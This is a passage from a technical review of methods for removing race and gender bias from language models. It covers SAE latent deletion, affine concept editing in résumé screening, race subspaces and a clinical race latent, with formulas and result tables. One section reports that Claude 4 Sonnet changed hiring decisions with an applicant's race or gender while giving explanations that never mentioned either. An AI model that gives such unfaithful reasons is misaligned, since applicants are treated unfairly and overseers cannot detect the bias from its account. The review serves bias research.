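SAEBench's other authors do not seem to have published a reply to the audit, and researchers have continued to use the score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) used SCR to test whether SAEs still work after some of a language model's weights are removed. Its example of the formula sets $A_{\text{base}}$ to 95%, the probe's accuracy on the biased data, and the best possible accuracy to 75%. These numbers make the denominator negative, so the score goes up as the deletion makes the classifier worse. The correct baseline is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data. If the paper's scores came from SAEBench's code, the mistake affects only the explanation.

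## Choosing which demographic latents to delete in Gemma-2-9B

SHIFT and SCR edit the input to a separate classifier. Shan and Mueller instead delete latents inside a model that writes its own answers, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their study, which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, tests whether this can weaken the model's association between nursing and women while it still recognises which names usually belong to women. They want to keep that knowledge because some tasks need it, such as translating names from minority groups. In other settings it is harder to say when a model should use race, as with the medical predictions that Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examine in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*

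### Five labelling tasks

Each prompt lists eight words, and the model must write a label from a short list after each one. In two tasks, the words are first names, and the model labels them by race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic) or by gender. There are 400 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender. In the other three tasks, the words come from a list of 41 professions, and the model labels them by race, gender or level of education, from high school to doctorate.

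The names have right answers, so Shan and Mueller score them by accuracy. Before any deletion, the model gets 94.9% right for race and 87.3% for gender. For the professions, they measure how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\,\log_2\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of a profession's answers that give label $c$, and $R(c)$ is the reference share. The reference is an even split for gender and race, and comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for education. A profession's skew is 1 bit if the model always gives the same gender, such as "Female" for nurses, and 2 bits if it always gives the same race. Before deletion, the average skew is 0.686 for gender and 0.910 for race.

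The prompts have no neutral option, so a model can only avoid skew by varying its answers. Each profession appears eight times per task, in different lists, so a perfect gender score for nurses would require four answers of "Female" and four of "Male".

### Attribution and correlation

Shan and Mueller took their latents from Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream and compared two ways of choosing which to delete.

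Attribution ranks latents by how much the log-probability of the answer's first token falls when each latent is deleted. Shan and Mueller estimated this effect with integrated gradients, as in SHIFT, and ranked the latents by its absolute size, so the list can include latents that make the answer less likely.

Correlation ranks latents by how closely their strength follows a demographic label. Let $f_i$ be the latent's strength, and let $z$ be 1 when the model answers "Female", for example, and 0 otherwise. The score is the absolute value of

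$$r_i=\frac{\text{Cov}(f_i,z)}{\sigma_{f_i}\,\sigma_z}$$

The two rules can select completely different latents. Suppose a latent fires at strength 0.1 on every name that the model calls female and never on the others. Its correlation is 1, even if deleting it barely changes any answer. Another latent might help the model write any kind of label in the right place. It would have a large effect on the answer while firing equally for women and men. SCR's attribution score, which Gadgil and colleagues also use, multiplies a latent's effect on a gender probe by the difference in its strength between groups, so it would rank neither highly.

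Shan and Mueller also tried the intersection of the attribution and correlation lists, and the non-overlap set, which contains the attribution latents that are not on the correlation list.

For each rule, they set the top 100 latents in each layer to zero at the last token of each name or profession, just before the model writes the label. The top 100 account for 75–85% of the total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the first. The paper doesn't give the total number of latents deleted, but Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the total could be as high as 4,200, or 2,100 if they edited every other layer, as they did in a later test. By comparison, SHIFT deleted 55 latents from Pythia-70M.

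### Results for race and gender

The table shows the results of deleting latents chosen on the name tasks and on the profession tasks. Lower skew is better.

| Latents deleted | Accuracy on names | Skew across professions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names, attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Names, correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Names, intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Professions, attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
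| Professions, correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Names, attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Names, correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Professions, attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Professions, correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

Attribution was clearly better for race. With latents chosen on names, it reduced the skew by 34% and lowered accuracy by two points. Correlation increased the skew whichever task the latents came from, and with latents from the profession task it also lowered accuracy on names by almost 14 points.

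Deleting only the latents on both lists (the intersection) nearly doubled the racial skew, yet deleting the whole attribution list, which includes those latents, gave the lowest skew in the table. The effect of deleting a latent evidently depends on which others are deleted with it. Neither rule accounts for this, because both score latents one at a time.

The improvement was also uneven across professions. With the best set of latents, racial skew fell by 1.45 bits for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

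The gender result is much weaker than the reported 6.1% reduction in bias suggests. Skew fell by an average of 0.042 bits over 41 professions, or about 1.7 bits in total. Shan and Mueller report that nearly all professions stayed exactly the same, while skew fell by 0.59 bits for cooks, 0.54 for CEOs and 0.54 for supervisors, which adds up to 1.67. When all eight answers for a profession agree, changing one lowers its skew from 1 bit to 0.456, a fall of 0.54. The whole reduction therefore seems to come from three or four changed answers out of about 328.

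The better evidence on gender comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation, as when "she" refers to an engineer. Deleting the attribution latents from the gender-and-professions task raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, or about 24 more correct sentences. Accuracy on the other 480 barely changed, from about 83% to 82%, so the accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from 13 points to 3.

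However, the choice of rule made almost no difference on Winogender. Deleting the latents chosen by correlation gave 78.6% on the same 240 sentences, although it had slightly increased the gender skew in the labelling task. Deleting the intersection gave 78.3%, and deleting the non-overlap set gave 78.9%. Those two sets have no latents in common, yet each achieved nearly the whole gain by itself. Perhaps the model represents the stereotype twice, but deleting almost any set of influential latents might also have this effect. Shan and Mueller did not delete random latents as a control, so we can't use their results to choose between these explanations.

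### Education and prior collapse

On education the ranking of the two rules reverses. All the latents in this table come from the education task.

| Latents deleted | Education skew | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.692 | 0.686 | 0.910 |
| Attribution | 2.969 | 0.619 | 0.821 |
| Correlation | 1.172 | 0.656 | 0.937 |

Deleting the latents chosen by correlation reduced the education skew by 31%, while deleting those chosen by attribution increased it by 75%. Shan and Mueller call the attribution failure "prior collapse", meaning that the model stops distinguishing between professions and falls back on one common answer, a bachelor's degree. Before the deletion, the model assigned counselors a master's degree 75% of the time and a bachelor's 25%. Afterwards, it answered "Bachelor" 86% of the time and "High school" 14%. For teachers, the answers changed from 75% bachelor's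 and 25% master's to 100% bachelor's.

This change in the model's answers greatly increases the measured skew. For example, if 65% of real counselors had a master's degree, 20% a bachelor's and 5% each of the other three levels, the skew would rise from 0.24 to 2.02 bits.

Choosing latents by correlation spread the answers out instead. The answers for teachers became 50% master's, 38% bachelor's and 12% high school. For lawyers, doctorates fell from 100% to 43%, with the rest split between master's and bachelor's degrees. American lawyers normally need a law doctorate, so the answers for them probably got worse, and a lower average skew doesn't mean that the answers improved for every profession.

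Shan and Mueller argue that the reversal occurs because the model encodes each kind of bias differently. In their account, the attribution latents for education are statistical shortcuts, and without them the model returns to the most frequent answer in its training data. They conclude that developers need to choose the rule separately for each demographic attribute.

The reference distributions suggest a simpler explanation. A model with no information about a profession can still get a perfect score on the race and gender tasks if its answers are evenly split, but the education task requires that information. Deleting information about professions could therefore look like debiasing on race and gender and like a collapse in performance on education.

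The cross-effects fit this explanation. The attribution latents from the education task lowered gender skew to 0.619, further than any set of latents chosen for gender did. The attribution latents from the gender-and-professions task raised education skew by 34%, to 2.266, and those from the race-and-professions task raised it by 19%. Accuracy on names would not reveal this damage, because labelling a name requires no knowledge of professions.

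### Side effects

Shan and Mueller checked output quality with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model (here GPT-2 Large). Deleting latents chosen by attribution raised perplexity by 30% on average, compared with 4% for latents chosen by correlation. The increase was 3.4% for the most successful race deletion and 70.5% for latents chosen by attribution on the gender-and-professions task. Because the outputs are short lists, higher perplexity mostly reflects stray punctuation and spacing. After deletions chosen on the race-and-professions task, an average of 73.6% of the labels were valid, and dropping the invalid ones can change the skew.

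The formatting problems may help explain which latents attribution selected. Shan and Mueller describe high-ranking latents that fire on dates and numbers, technical language and programming syntax, none of which is obviously about race or gender. They suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. But the prompts require a rigid list format, and latents for numbers and code may simply help the model produce it. A person following SHIFT would have had little reason to call these latents demographic.

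The race result also depends on word order. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every deletion reduced accuracy on names and increased racial skew. Gender skew still fell, but so did accuracy on names. Shan and Mueller deleted latents at the label here, instead of at the name or profession, so both the prompt and the edit changed. Even so, a developer could hardly rely on a racial debiasing method that works for "engineer – Asian" but increases skew for "Asian – engineer".

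In Gemma-2-2B, attribution reduced racial skew by only 2.5–3.9%. Gender skew fell by about 24%, but it started at only 0.115 bits, so the absolute reduction was smaller than in Gemma-2-9B.

Earlier work found that a latent's label does not reliably predict its side effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, from a dictionary of 34 million. Unlike deletion, steering changes the activations even when the latent does not fire. For all 29 latents, steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but stronger steering did a lot.

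Within that range, turning up a latent for discussions of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the latent does not particularly activate on texts about age. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes an example in which the model completes a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At steering strength 5, it used "she" and commented that nursing is a female-dominated field, and at strength 12 it wrote about elementary school teachers instead.

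A latent for presenting multiple perspectives did better, reducing the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17% at strength 5, while accuracy on the benchmark held steady. Anthropic concluded that a latent's effect on the output need not match the contexts in which it fires. This is a good reason to compare attribution with correlation, which is based only on when a latent fires.

Hegde's 2024 workshop paper, *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, presents SAEs more optimistically, as a way to find and reduce gender bias without retraining the model or building specialised datasets. Its abstract gives no figures for bias or side effects, so it adds little evidence on selectivity.

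### The missing comparison with a whole direction

Full linear erasure is meant to remove the model's ability to recognize gender or race along with the stereotype. After LEACE, fitted to the activations for women's and men's names, no linear probe could tell the two groups apart at that layer. If later layers could not recover the difference either, the model would label about 50% of the names correctly for gender and 25% for race, because the names are balanced. Deleting latents looks far more selective, since it cut the skew by a third while the model kept 92.9% accuracy on race.

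Shan and Mueller did not run LEACE, INLP or any other linear edit, so the selectivity advantage remains untested. Erasure at one layer might leave plenty of information for later layers to use, and a direction fitted to names might or might not affect how the model labels professions. The correlation rule is the closest thing in the study to a linear baseline, since it also uses the covariance between activations and a label. It is a poor substitute because it ignores how strongly a latent fires and leaves everything outside the top 100 latents in place.

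Linear edits can also be selective if they use labels for what to keep. Holstege and colleagues tested this with prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", by measuring how much a model's choice of pronoun depended on stereotypes and how much on factual gender. LEACE and SAL greatly reduced both. SPLICE, the method Holstege and colleagues introduced, greatly reduced reliance on stereotypes but preserved or increased reliance on factual gender. They didn't compare SPLICE with latent deletion, but their result shows that an edit can be selective without an SAE.

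There is also evidence that stereotypes and factual gender are hard to separate inside a model. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared factual prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't" with stereotyped ones such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where the expected next word is "she". For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connections between model components) that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for guessing gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance at identifying gender from a pronoun. Deleting the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers in Llama and Olmo-7B also made the models much worse at factual gender, yet some bias benchmarks showed an apparent improvement.

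This doesn't refute Shan and Mueller, because a neuron often mixes several concepts that an SAE may be able to separate. The two studies also used different models, and Shan and Mueller could not repeat their deletions on Llama because the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. But Veloso and Schütze tested more kinds of factual knowledge, including pronouns for words like "sister", while the labelling task only tests names. Gemma could still do well on names after losing some of this other knowledge.

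A direct comparison would need little new data because the 400 names already have race and gender labels. One could fit LEACE or a difference-in-means direction at the same layers and token positions, then run the same tasks. Partial edits, which remove only some of the component along the direction, would show how much a linear method lowers recognition for each reduction in skew. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen active latents would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right ones.

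## Removing race and gender directions from hiring decisions

An employer who uses a language model to screen applicants wants it to ignore race and gender altogether. The edit doesn't need the selectivity that Shan and Mueller wanted, so removing a whole direction is a reasonable choice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this by applying affine concept editing (ACE) to models that decide whom to interview. Both had previously worked on deleting latents, Karvonen on SCR and Marks on SHIFT, but here they edited directions.

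### Résumés that differ only in names and pronouns

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés of information technology workers. They gave each résumé to the model several times, changing only the name and pronouns, for example from Tamika Williams (she/her) to Todd Baker (he/him). The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the applicant should get an interview. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. Each race appears with both genders, so a group's rate is usually based on 222 decisions, and one changed answer moves it by 0.45 percentage points.

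Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair hiring. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work. They also worked here in simple prompts, where the race gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 2 points or less in all four open models.

The gaps appeared when the prompts became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some runs told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With Meta's description, the race gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to almost 12. With single instructions, it reached nearly 15.

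Three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had race gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give brief reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also required top candidates. People outside the companies can't edit these models' activations, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that prompt instructions are one of the few remedies they have.

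When realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused this bias, but the commercial models' gaps were about as large without them.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's identity, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. In their example, the model recommends Williams for an interview because her skills from government work are transferable, and rejects Baker partly because his experience is mostly in government and the military. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also looks for biases that models fail to mention, using résumés that differ only in identity signals such as names and memberships.

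Larger audits found gaps in the same direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. In ten pairs of models with and without this training, the training made both advantages about five times as large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a similar change over time. Of its fourteen models, all those released since 2024 have either no race gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black applicants.

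### Affine concept editing

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, introduced ACE to control whether a model refuses a request. They reasoned that projection sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, but zero has no special meaning. Typical activations may be far from it, and a model usually shows a behaviour to some degree. They therefore measure the component from a meaningful reference point, such as the mean activation on requests that the model answers.

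Let $\mu_-$ be the mean activation without refusal, $\mu_+$ the mean with refusal, and $r=\mu_+-\mu_-$ their difference. Writing $\text{proj}_r$ for the component along $r$, the edit is

$$x'=x-\text{proj}_r(x)+\text{proj}_r(\mu_-)+\alpha\,r$$

The first subtraction is ordinary projection. The other two terms return the activation to the level of the no-refusal mean when $\alpha=0$ and to that of the refusal mean when $\alpha=1$. For hiring, neither group's mean is a suitable target, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint, $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

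Their version works as follows:

1. Run the model on synthetic texts about people of both groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations over all tokens. This gives two means, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, at each layer.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction $u$.
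3. Project both means onto $u$ and take the midpoint, $b=\tfrac12(u\cdot\mu_++u\cdot\mu_-)$.
4. While the model reads a résumé, set the component of every activation along $u$ to $b$.

The last step uses the formula

$$x'=x-(u\cdot x-b)\,u$$

with one such correction for race and another for gender. Karvonen and Marks apply it to every token at every layer, whereas Marshall and colleagues edited a single layer near the middle of the model.

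The synthetic texts are scenarios, each about a paragraph long, that a language model wrote for a 2023 discrimination study by Tamkin and colleagues. They cover decisions such as hiring and credit. Karvonen and Marks fitted the directions to these texts rather than to the résumés to test whether the edit would also work on a different kind of document.

### Zero or the midpoint

Suppose the two groups' mean activations project to 3 and 5 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 4. If one applicant's activation projects to 4.8 and another's to 3.1, moving both to the midpoint changes them by 0.8 and 0.9. Zero-ablation, which is ordinary projection, moves both to 0, changing them by 4.8 and 3.1.

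A newly trained linear classifier could do equally well after either edit. But the model's later layers are unchanged, and they learned to process values between about 3 and 5. Zero is outside that range, so it may change the model's output in ways unrelated to race.

Deleting a latent carries less of this risk, since most latents are usually at zero anyway.

In preliminary tests, zero-ablation worked for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, but it left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations caused the failure. If the two means in the example were 3,000 and 3,002, zero-ablation would move a typical activation by about 3,000 and the midpoint edit would move it by about 1. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report where Gemma-3's means lie along the race and gender directions.

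Marshall and colleagues had seen the same failure in a recurrent model, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments when they zeroed the refusal direction, but coherent text when they used ACE. They also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments on refusal. It controlled refusal no better than the simpler direction did, and often worse, so a stronger guarantee against linear probes does not necessarily give better control of a model's behaviour.

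Karvonen and Marks's edit has no such guarantee. Linear erasure requires the groups to have equal means, and dividing by the standard deviations turns $u$ away from the difference in means. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then $u$ points along (2, 1). After the edit, the means still differ by (−0.4, 0.8), so a new probe could use this difference to predict race. Karvonen and Marks accept the change of direction because it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general abilities. They judge the edit by the model's decisions. They also edit every layer, so later edits may remove what earlier ones missed.

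### Interview rates before and after the edit

The table gives results with Meta's company description, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gender gap favours women.

| Model | White / Black rate before | White / Black rate after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
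| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | 2.6 | 0.7 |

All four race gaps fell below one point. With General Motors' description and the demand for top candidates, the edit also reduced race gaps from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to 0.6 or less. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was usually under 1% and always below 2.5%.

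That limit applies to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another, but the average is only 0.7. Its average gender gap regardless of direction fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3. Some of this may be chance, since 5.4 points is 12 decisions out of 222. The race result is much more secure. The largest race gap with any single instruction fell from 14.9 points to 3.2 in this setting.

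An edit can close a gap by raising one group's acceptance rate or lowering the other's. On Mistral, Black applicants' rate fell by almost 13 points and White applicants' rate hardly changed. On Gemma-3 12B, both groups' rates ended well above the favoured group's original rate. Karvonen and Marks say that changes in the average acceptance rate mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this can't explain the 13.5-point rise on Gemma-3 12B. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept applicants in general.

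The midpoint between two groups' activations does not correspond to the midpoint between their interview rates. Karvonen and Marks computed the activation midpoint on short synthetic scenarios, and the activations of long résumés may lie elsewhere. In simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. An employer could correct a general shift in acceptance rates by making the prompt more or less strict, but would have to check that this didn't bring the bias back.

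The edit reduced general ability only slightly in three of the four models. Karvonen and Marks measured this ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, on which the unedited models scored between 73% and 80%. Scores fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B.

A company could turn the edit on only when screening candidates, so a lower score on MMLU's chemistry questions need not matter. Whether the edited model still picks good candidates is more important. MMLU doesn't measure this, and the résumés can't be used to test it because they come with no record of who deserved an interview.

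Karvonen and Marks report no control in which they edited random directions in the same way. Such a control would help with Gemma-3 12B, where the general rise in acceptance suggests that the edit does more than remove race and gender. It seems less necessary for Gemma-2 27B, where both acceptance rates barely moved and the gap still closed.

### Race inferred from a college

Employers sometimes hide names from résumé screeners, but other details can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

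The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points. The same edit, with directions fitted to the synthetic texts, reduced the gaps to between 0.3 and 2.1 points. This is the paper's best evidence that the race direction represents more than a list of names.

On Gemma-3 12B, the edit reversed the bias. The unedited model favoured Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points, and the edited one favoured Georgetown and Emory by 2.1, with a gap in that direction for each of the four instructions. The edit may have overcorrected, or the model may mildly favour Georgetown and Emory for other reasons, such as prestige, which its response to race had outweighed. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college signals more than race, but argue that race must account for a large part of the gap, because an edit fitted to race alone removes most of it.

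This test would be hard for latent deletion. A latent that fires on typically Black names may not fire on "Morehouse College", so someone deleting latents would also have to find the latents for colleges. ACE only requires that mentioning the college shift activations along the same direction as the names do.

### Nguyen and Tan's race subspace

Earlier the same year, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a more elaborate linear edit in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short invented profiles of university and job applicants. Each job profile gives a name, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals.

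The bias favoured different groups here. Gemma made offers to 69.5% of applicants with White names and 62.0% with Black names, and it also favoured Asian over Latino applicants. Llama favoured Asian and Latino applicants over the other two groups. Midpoint editing can handle both patterns because it moves every applicant to the same value, so the user doesn't need to know which group the model favours.

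Nguyen and Tan measure bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants of all four races. For each profile, they take the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), then average over profiles and multiply by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile succeeds for exactly two races. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions. Each profile with differing decisions contributes either 43.3 or 50 to the average, so race changed the outcome for roughly three profiles in ten.

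Telling these models to avoid bias did not work. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score on hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several other instructions made it reject every candidate.

To find race inside the model, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace (a set of directions) by swapping parts of activations. Let $h_t$ be the activation for one applicant, $h_s$ that for another, and $P$ the projection onto the subspace. The swap produces

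$$h'=(I-P)\,h_t+P\,h_s$$

Training adjusts $P$ so that the model's answer after the swap matches the answer it would give for an applicant with the first applicant's qualifications and the second applicant's name. For Gemma, the best subspaces had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions and achieved this match in 84–85% of test cases at the last token of the prompt.

Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. Averaging replaces the part inside the subspace with its average over many applicants, which is similar to midpoint editing but uses 500 directions instead of one. Projection sets that part to zero. The table gives Gemma's bias scores, with the change in the average acceptance rate in brackets.

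| Setting | No edit | Averaging | Projection | Projecting out a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 (+5.0) | 2.60 (+7.6) | 0.00 (−55.4) |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 (+2.3) | 0.00 (−64.4) | 0.00 (−64.4) |
| Hiring, subspace from admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 12.22 (−55.6) | 3.95 (+5.7) |
| Admissions in list format, subspace from running text | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 0.00 (−40.9) | 6.52 (+23.0) |

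Averaging cut the bias by 57% on admissions and 38% on hiring. Projection reduced it more on admissions, but on hiring it made the model reject every applicant, so outcomes were equal but the decisions were useless. Zero-ablation on Gemma-3 had the same problem. Removing 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone, so the cause is probably the size of the edit rather than the loss of race information.

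The race subspace transferred from admissions to hiring, where averaging over it cut the bias by 63%. Averaging over the random subspace cut it by 46%, so only part of the improvement seems to depend on identifying the race subspace. When Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of running text, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. When the profiles explicitly stated the applicant's race, averaging over the race subspace lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation lowered it to 5.05, so targeting the subspace contributed little. On Llama, averaging reduced bias by 32% on admissions and failed on hiring.

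Karvonen and Marks's edits transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's, both from synthetic scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer and one token. Nguyen and Tan also trained their subspace to change the model's answers, at the token just before the answer. With 500 dimensions, the subspace may have captured something about the yes-or-no decision in that particular prompt as well as race. Karvonen and Marks used a difference in means over all tokens of many scenarios, which is less likely to pick up details of one prompt. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

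### Sparse autoencoders on the hiring task

No one seems to have published a test of latent deletion on these résumés. Karvonen and Marks used SAEs only to look for early signs of bias. They ranked latents about a quarter of the way through each model by their estimated effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Models with more race and gender latents near the top of the list tended to show larger gaps on realistic prompts. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

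Comparing SAE latents with linear directions would be fairly easy, since Google has published SAEs for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Researchers could use the synthetic texts that provide the directions to choose latents as well, then compare the gaps, acceptance rates and MMLU scores. Deleting a race latent in clinical tasks has given weaker results than ACE gave in hiring, but the tasks are too different to show which method works better.

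The nearest evidence comes from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which searched for race latents in mortgage decisions and found none. It used Gemma-3 12B, one of the models Karvonen and Marks edited. On 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, the model approved 27.3% of those with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But adding the average difference in activations between Black and White applications turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White names into denials. Shifting the activations for Black applications in the opposite direction had much less effect.

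This result favours directions over latents for finding race, but it is weaker evidence about removing it. The strongest steering added 40 times the average difference between the groups, whereas a midpoint edit moves a typical activation by about half the average difference. Steering this strong can change a model's decisions even if the model does not ordinarily use race to make them.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) repeated the hiring task with a modified prompt and three smaller models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) and found no significant race or gender gap in hiring rates. Their description of the prompt mentions a role, a résumé and a question, but not company culture, so this result may just match the small gaps Karvonen and Marks found with simple prompts.

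Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction in the models' activations that represents how expert a person seems. They took the difference in mean activations between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by self-declared beginners. Adding this direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. They report that a person's demographics also shift activations along this direction, even when decisions are equal. Race could therefore influence a decision through the model's estimate of competence. Removing only the race direction at one late layer might miss that influence, which is a reason to edit from the first layer on, as Karvonen and Marks did.

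Neither Fuentes and Mueller nor Wang and colleagues tested a method for removing bias, but Wang and colleagues found a bias against disabled candidates that the existing edit, ACE, doesn't address. Models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones, and in the matched pairs this training made the penalty about two and a half times as large. ACE needs a separate direction for each attribute, so before it can help, someone has to think of disability, collect texts about disabled and non-disabled people, and fit a direction to them.

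## Deleting a race latent in clinical tasks

A sparse autoencoder might reveal what a model associates with race before anyone suspects a particular bias. Ahsan and Wallace (ICLR 2026) tested this on medical text. They found a latent for Black identity, examined what other text activates it, and deleted it to see whether the model's answers became less biased.

### Finding the latent

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents at the middle layer of each. The texts were discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from the MIMIC-III database. There was one summary per adult patient, and all the patients had reported their race as Black or White.

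Each token in a summary has its own set of latent strengths. To get one number per latent for the whole note, Ahsan and Wallace took the highest strength at any token:

$$z_{n,i}=\max_t f_i(x_{n,t})$$

Taking the maximum preserves a single telling word in a long note, which an average would dilute. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict the patient's race, $y_n$, from these numbers:

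$$\min_{\beta,c}\ \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \beta\cdot z_n+c\right)+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

The last term is an L1 penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small number of latents that a person can read. In both models, the latent with the largest weight was one for the term "African-American", which Ahsan and Wallace call the Black latent.

This latent alone identifies race only partly, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC here is the chance that a random Black patient's note scores higher on the latent than a random White patient's, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

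Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. If the latent fired only on such mentions, in a share $q$ of Black patients' notes and in no White patients' notes, its AUROC would be $0.5+q/2$. An AUROC of 0.72 would then require mentions in 44% of Black patients' notes. That is possible only if Black patients make up less than a tenth of the sample and nearly all the mentions concern them. The latent more likely responds to other words too.

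The passages on which it fires most strongly confirm this. In the 2B model, they mention "African-American" and "black", and also preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy), which are more common among Black women. Others describe a son in prison, gunshot wounds from an altercation with police, and a heart attack from cocaine use. The 9B model's latent fires on gunshot wounds too, and on uterine fibroids. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent that fires on cocaine abuse and on jail for armed robbery.

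These selected examples don't show how often the latent fires on "cocaine" in White patients' notes, or whether the notes had mentioned race before the passage in question.

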